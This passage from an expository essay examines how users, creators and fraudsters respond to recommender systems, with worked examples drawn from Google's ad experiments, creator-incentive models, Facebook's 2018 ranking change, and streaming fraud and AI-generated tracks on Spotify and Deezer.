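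Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that ad quality drove the change in users. They measured quality by the relevance of the ads people had seen or clicked on and by the quality of the pages those ads led to. Google could therefore use measurements from a short trial to predict the long-term response to many new changes. These predictions rested on few data points, because each one was a study of about three months, so the researchers kept their models simple to avoid fitting noise. The models also did not cover changes to page design, which were much harder to predict.

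Because of these results, Google changed its ad-ranking auction in 2011 to account for how showing an ad would affect users later. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. A short trial would have made the cut look unprofitable. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 10% at once, but users eventually become 15% less likely to click. Revenue then ends up 6.5% lower, since 1.10 × 0.85 is 0.935. Google reports that the reduction was good for both users and the business, though it does not give the figures. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, designed experiments on how members' behaviour changes over time under different ads, for a feed in which revenue and engagement often conflict.

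The stochastic approach worked here because the response was smooth, settled at a new level and had a cause that Google could measure. The ten curves come close to being the recorded distribution map that Kehrenberg and colleagues could not find in the literature, but only for average willingness to click. They describe the population as a whole, and individual users may have learned at very different speeds.

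A minimax designer who feared ads blindness would also have cut the number of ads, but would not have known how many to cut. A wrong choice can be expensive. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 Facebook users to install a browser extension that either hid nearly all ads or replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones. Hiding 82% of the ads increased the time people spent on Facebook by only 6%. A platform that cut this many ads for fear of losing users would have given up most of its advertising for a small increase in use. Removing the targeting sharply reduced clicks on ads and also reduced people's long-run engagement, so reducing personalisation made the service less attractive to the users it might have been meant to protect.

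## How creators, sellers and fraudsters respond to recommender systems

Unlike most users, people who supply a recommender's content often try to influence it, because being recommended brings them money or attention. A band may learn to write the kind of song that the ranking favours. A scammer may instead falsify the data that the ranking uses, by uploading a song under a better-known band's name or paying for bots to play it thousands of times.

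A model that suits musicians may fail badly on scammers who use bots to inflate play counts. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), for example, studies how a platform can use exposure to encourage good work from newcomers, but assumes that no one manipulates the system. A platform that relied on such a model would promote any track the bots played.

### When creators specialise and when they converge

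Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, study creators who compete for a fixed amount of attention. A user's tastes are a vector c, and each creator chooses a vector s of length 1 to represent their content. The chance that the recommender shows a user one creator's item instead of a rival's is proportional to

exp(c · s / τ)

where the dot product c · s measures how well the item matches the user. If the temperature τ is close to zero, the best match gets all of the user's attention. A higher τ spreads attention more evenly, as happens when a platform explores by recommending some items at random.

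Suppose half of all listeners like only jazz, half like only metal, and three musicians all play an equal blend of the two. Each gets a third of the listening. If τ is 0.1, a musician who switches to pure jazz gets 90% of the jazz listening and almost none of the metal, or 45% of the total. If τ is 1, a musician who makes the same switch gets only 40% of the jazz listening and 20% of the metal, or 30% of the total, and so does better by keeping the blend.

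Hron and colleagues prove that when τ, which sets how much the recommender explores, is high enough, creators gain almost nothing by moving away from content aimed at the average user. When τ is low, they look for niches and defend them, or keep changing their content without settling. The result for high τ is surprising because exploration is supposed to help niche content find an audience. It also complicates the case for learning by experiment. A designer who explores to find out what users like may change what creators make, and that downside does not appear in the loss during the experiment.

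In the preceding model, every item has the same quality. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) lets creators choose the length of an item's vector as well as its direction. A longer vector means higher quality, and its production cost is its length raised to a power k. The recommender always shows each user the best match.

A jazz song of quality 1 is the vector (1, 0), a metal song of quality 1 is (0, 1), and each costs 1. A single song that pleases both audiences equally well is (1, 1), whose length is √2, so it costs 2^(k/2). When k is below 2, this blend is cheaper than the two separate songs together, and when k is above 2 it is dearer. The threshold in their theorem is also 2 for these audiences. Up to that point there is an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same blend, and beyond it creators always spread across genres. For two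 equally large audiences whose tastes differ by an angle A, the threshold is

k* = 2 / (1 − cos A)

If the angle is 60° instead of 90°, the threshold rises to 4, because one song can more easily please both audiences.

Creators who all make the same blend compete away their profits, whereas specialists can keep some. Adding competitors does not necessarily improve what users see. With one listener and k = 1, the equilibrium formula implies that the better of two songs has an average quality of 0.67, while the best of eleven averages 0.52. With more competitors, each creator is less likely to win the listener and so invests less.

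A platform can also reward creators with exposure. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, find that an ad-funded platform makes the most profit when its algorithm shows people some content they would be better off without, because the exposure encourages creators to produce more.

### Checking a ranking before creators adapt

Platforms usually test a new ranking on a random group of users, but Hron and colleagues explain that this reveals little about how creators will respond. To give two groups of creators different rankings, the platform would have to restrict each creator's work to part of the audience. Creators also take time to adapt, so the trial may end before they change anything.

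Their alternative is to fit the recommender to existing data and compute which content would benefit creators most. They tried this using data from 943 MovieLens film raters and 13,698 Last.fm listeners, with 10 or 100 simulated creators. When τ was 1, the creators converged on almost the same content in both data sets. Describing each item with 50 numbers instead of 3 led creators to aim more of their content at men, who made up 71% of the MovieLens users.

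The audit is a response model and can be wrong in the same ways as any other. It assumes that creators know users' tastes and can give their content any position they like. Hron and colleagues consider this assumption imperfect but reasonable for popular YouTubers, who have detailed audience statistics and learn by trial and error. They did not compare the audit's predictions with real creators' behaviour.

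### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook began to favour posts that prompted "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal company documents to describe the results. Facebook measured success in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected.

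That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising it or arguing about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they were worth 480,000 likes. The chief executive wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative.

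These publishers and politicians wanted reach and did not care whether Facebook's predictions were accurate. A designer who had modelled that aim could have foreseen that they would provoke more arguments. Older posts would have been a poor guide because publishers had written them for a different ranking, the same problem Lucas described in economic policy.

The evidence that publishers changed their behaviour is suggestive but uneven. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the ranking, and the Polish figure is one team's own estimate. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism compared 12 European news organisations in the 12 weeks before and after the announcement. Their interactions on Facebook fell by 9.4% on average, but individual changes ranged from a fall of about a third to a rise of 14%. Four outlets barely changed how often they posted, four posted less and four posted more.

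How publishers responded depended largely on how they made money. The Times and other papers that relied on subscriptions saw little reason to change. TgCom24, an Italian news outlet that relied more on advertising, set up a new social media unit and chose more topics that encourage "an intense debate between users". A designer who assumed that all publishers respond alike would have been wrong about many of them. A bank makes the same mistake if it assumes that all applicants respond alike when some can raise their scores more easily than others.

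The Finnish tabloid Iltalehti kept posting as before to see what Facebook's new ranking did. Publishers and Facebook were therefore each trying to learn how the other responded. A managing editor at another Finnish paper complained that after a change, nobody can tell which results come from the algorithm and which from the publisher's own decisions.

Longer records make it even harder to blame a single change. *The institutional impacts of algorithmic distribution* (Bailo, Meese and Hurcombe, 2021) analysed about 2.1 million Facebook posts by 32 Australian news outlets from 2014 to 2020. Engagement with news had been falling since 2016. Comments rose after the change, peaking in May 2019 at 56% above their early 2017 level, but the two public broadcasters received most of the increase. Bailo and colleagues make no causal claim and suggest that users' habits were also changing.

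Facebook found a partial remedy, which was to reduce the extra weight its ranking gave to posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that doing this for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to the documents, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if that would reduce engagement. By then the company understood the response to its ranking reasonably well, so a better response model would not have settled whether to extend the change.

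### Passing one thing off as another

Shortly before the 2018 change, Facebook began to demote clickbait, which withholds information so that people will click, and posts that openly ask for likes. Such posts attract the clicks and likes that interesting posts get, without being interesting. But the new ranking heavily rewarded comments, and a rule against asking for comments does not catch a post that gets them by starting an argument.

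Bonk (2026), in *Scammers have been inserting fake songs onto real artist's pages on Spotify*, reports that a distribution loophole lets scammers collect royalties on fake songs that appear under real bands' names. According to Begeek's *Spotify piégé par de faux morceaux IA sur de vraies pages d'artistes* (2026), the scammer generates a song and a cover with AI, sends them to a distributor such as DistroKid, and ticks boxes claiming to be the band. The same scam works on Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music. Begeek adds that Spotify's promised fixes do not solve the underlying problem.

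The band's own fans may play such a song, and a filter trained to recognise bots would not flag those plays because they are real. Checking who uploaded the song would work better and would not require a model of how fraudsters behave.

### Fake plays on Deezer

Streaming fraud mainly exploits the way services pay royalties, though fake plays can also distort the recommendations of a system that learns from them. Services pay royalties from a limited pool, so every payment to a fraudster leaves less for everyone else, according to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. If 2% of plays are fake and the service pays equally for each play, honest musicians lose 2% of their royalties.

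Wendel (2026), writing for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the French streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of plays, and up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If that rate still holds, fraudulent plays of AI-generated tracks make up at most about 2.6% of all plays on Deezer.

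Deezer labels the AI-generated tracks it detects, keeps them out of recommendations and does not pay for plays it identifies as fake. It removed more than 42 million tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. According to GBH's *AI generated music is here to stay* (2025), the removal also showed how many people would play this music without a recommendation.

Removing tracks from recommendations raises the fraudulent share of their plays, because many listeners find music through recommendations while bots go straight to their tracks. Suppose there are 85 fake plays for every 15 real ones. If recommendations would have brought another 45 real plays, the fraudulent share without the removal would be 59%. The estimated share rose from about 70% in mid-2025 to as much as 85%, but that does not by itself show that fraud increased.

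Uploads of AI-generated music kept growing despite these defences. Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer rolls out AI tagging system to fight streaming fraud* reports about 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports around 60,000 a day by January 2026. This growth does not prove that the defences failed, since generating a song costs almost nothing, a distributor can send it to many services at once, and some uploaders are presumably not fraudsters. Deezer now licenses its detector to others, and Olivier (2026), in *Le streaming musical veut mieux faire le ménage contre la fraude*, reports new commitments across the music industry to identify fake plays. If fraudsters move to whichever service checks least, these joint efforts should achieve more than one company can alone.

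### Why fraudsters are not pure adversaries

Fraudsters want money and have costs, so unlike a zero-sum opponent, they may give up. Suppose a fake play costs 0.1 cents and earns 0.4 cents if nobody detects it. Once the service catches more than three quarters of fake plays, the fraudster loses money and has a reason to stop. A designer who assumed a zero-sum opponent would keep tightening the filter beyond that point, rejecting a larger number of honest musicians to stop unprofitable fraud.

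Estimating fraud from past cases has the opposite weakness, because it can miss new methods. If the fraudster in this example finds a method that the service catches only half the time, each fake play brings in 0.2 cents on average and fraud becomes profitable again. The service's records cover the old method, so its filter may look as accurate as before. Deezer's detector is similarly limited, because it recognises music from the most widely used generators and the company can add others only once it has examples of their output. Wendel reports significant progress on detecting music from generators for which Deezer has no specific examples, which would shorten the time a new generator goes unnoticed.

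In the coin example, an outdated estimate can greatly increase a forecaster's risk. Suppose somebody can secretly swap a coin with β = 0.4 for one with β = −0.4. A forecaster who still announces 1 after the swap has a risk of 0.9 instead of 0.1, while announcing 0.5 has a risk of 0.25 with either coin. Announcing 1 is better only if the forecaster is right about which coin is in use on more than 81% of tosses. But if each swap costs more than it earns, nobody will make it, and the forecaster can safely rely on the estimate. The designer therefore needs to know both the fraudster's current method and how much it would cost the fraudster to change it.

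Guarding against the worst case makes little sense when a musician writes shorter songs because the ranking favours them, since the change is gradual and visible, and a designer can learn from it. Worst-case design suits fraud better, provided that the uncertainty set contains only methods that could be profitable. As in the image-recognition experiments, the narrower set reduces accuracy less but gives less protection against methods outside it.

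### What filters cost honest suppliers

Product reviews show both kinds of mistake on a small scale. Suppose a mediocre product has 20 honest reviews averaging 3.5 stars, and the seller raises the average to 4 by adding ten fake five-star reviews. A cautious site could assume that any product may have up to ten fake reviews and ignore each product's ten highest ratings, which would bring this product's average back to 3.5.

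An honest competitor with 15 five-star reviews, 10 four-star and 5 three-star has an average of 4.33, which the same rule lowers to 4. A newcomer with ten honest reviews has none left. If the dishonest seller buys 20 fake reviews instead of ten, the mediocre product is back at 4 stars, the same as the honest competitor. The rule therefore harms small sellers most, and still fails against a fraudster with a slightly larger budget.

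A filter that looks for the wording of past fake reviews would spare the newcomer, but it would miss fakes written in a new style. The site could use both, applying the cautious rule only where a burst of new reviews looks suspicious, though an honest product that suddenly becomes popular would look suspicious too.

Even rare detection errors would affect many people on Deezer, which receives roughly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day and about as many others. If its detector wrongly flagged 1% of the other tracks, it would keep about 900 a day out of recommendations, or nearly 330,000 a year. If it missed 1% of the AI-generated tracks, a similar number could appear in recommendations. Missed tracks may do less harm, because a fraudster still earns nothing from them if Deezer catches the fake plays.

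Filtering out AI-generated music also removes music that isn't fraudulent. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, according to Deezer's internal data, although 74% of streaming users think they have none. Some listeners might remove this music if they knew, and labels let them decide. Wrongly labelling a musician's work does less harm than excluding it from recommendations, and exclusion does less harm than deletion, so a service can label music on weaker evidence than it would need to exclude or delete it.

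A change to a platform's ranking can ruin suppliers that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. Digiday's *Viral publishers see sharp engagement drops on Facebook* reports that the publisher LittleThings closed after Facebook's 2018 change cut its unpaid reach by 75%. A platform that keeps changing its ranking to stay ahead of fraudsters exposes honest suppliers to this risk with each change.

Filters can also create the evidence that seems to justify them. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Deezer plans to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that have gone unplayed for months. If the detector wrongly flags a little-known musician's song, the song disappears from recommendations and fewer people find it. If nobody plays it for months, it qualifies for deletion. The lack of plays then looks like a lack of demand, and Deezer has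 no listening data that could reveal the mistake.
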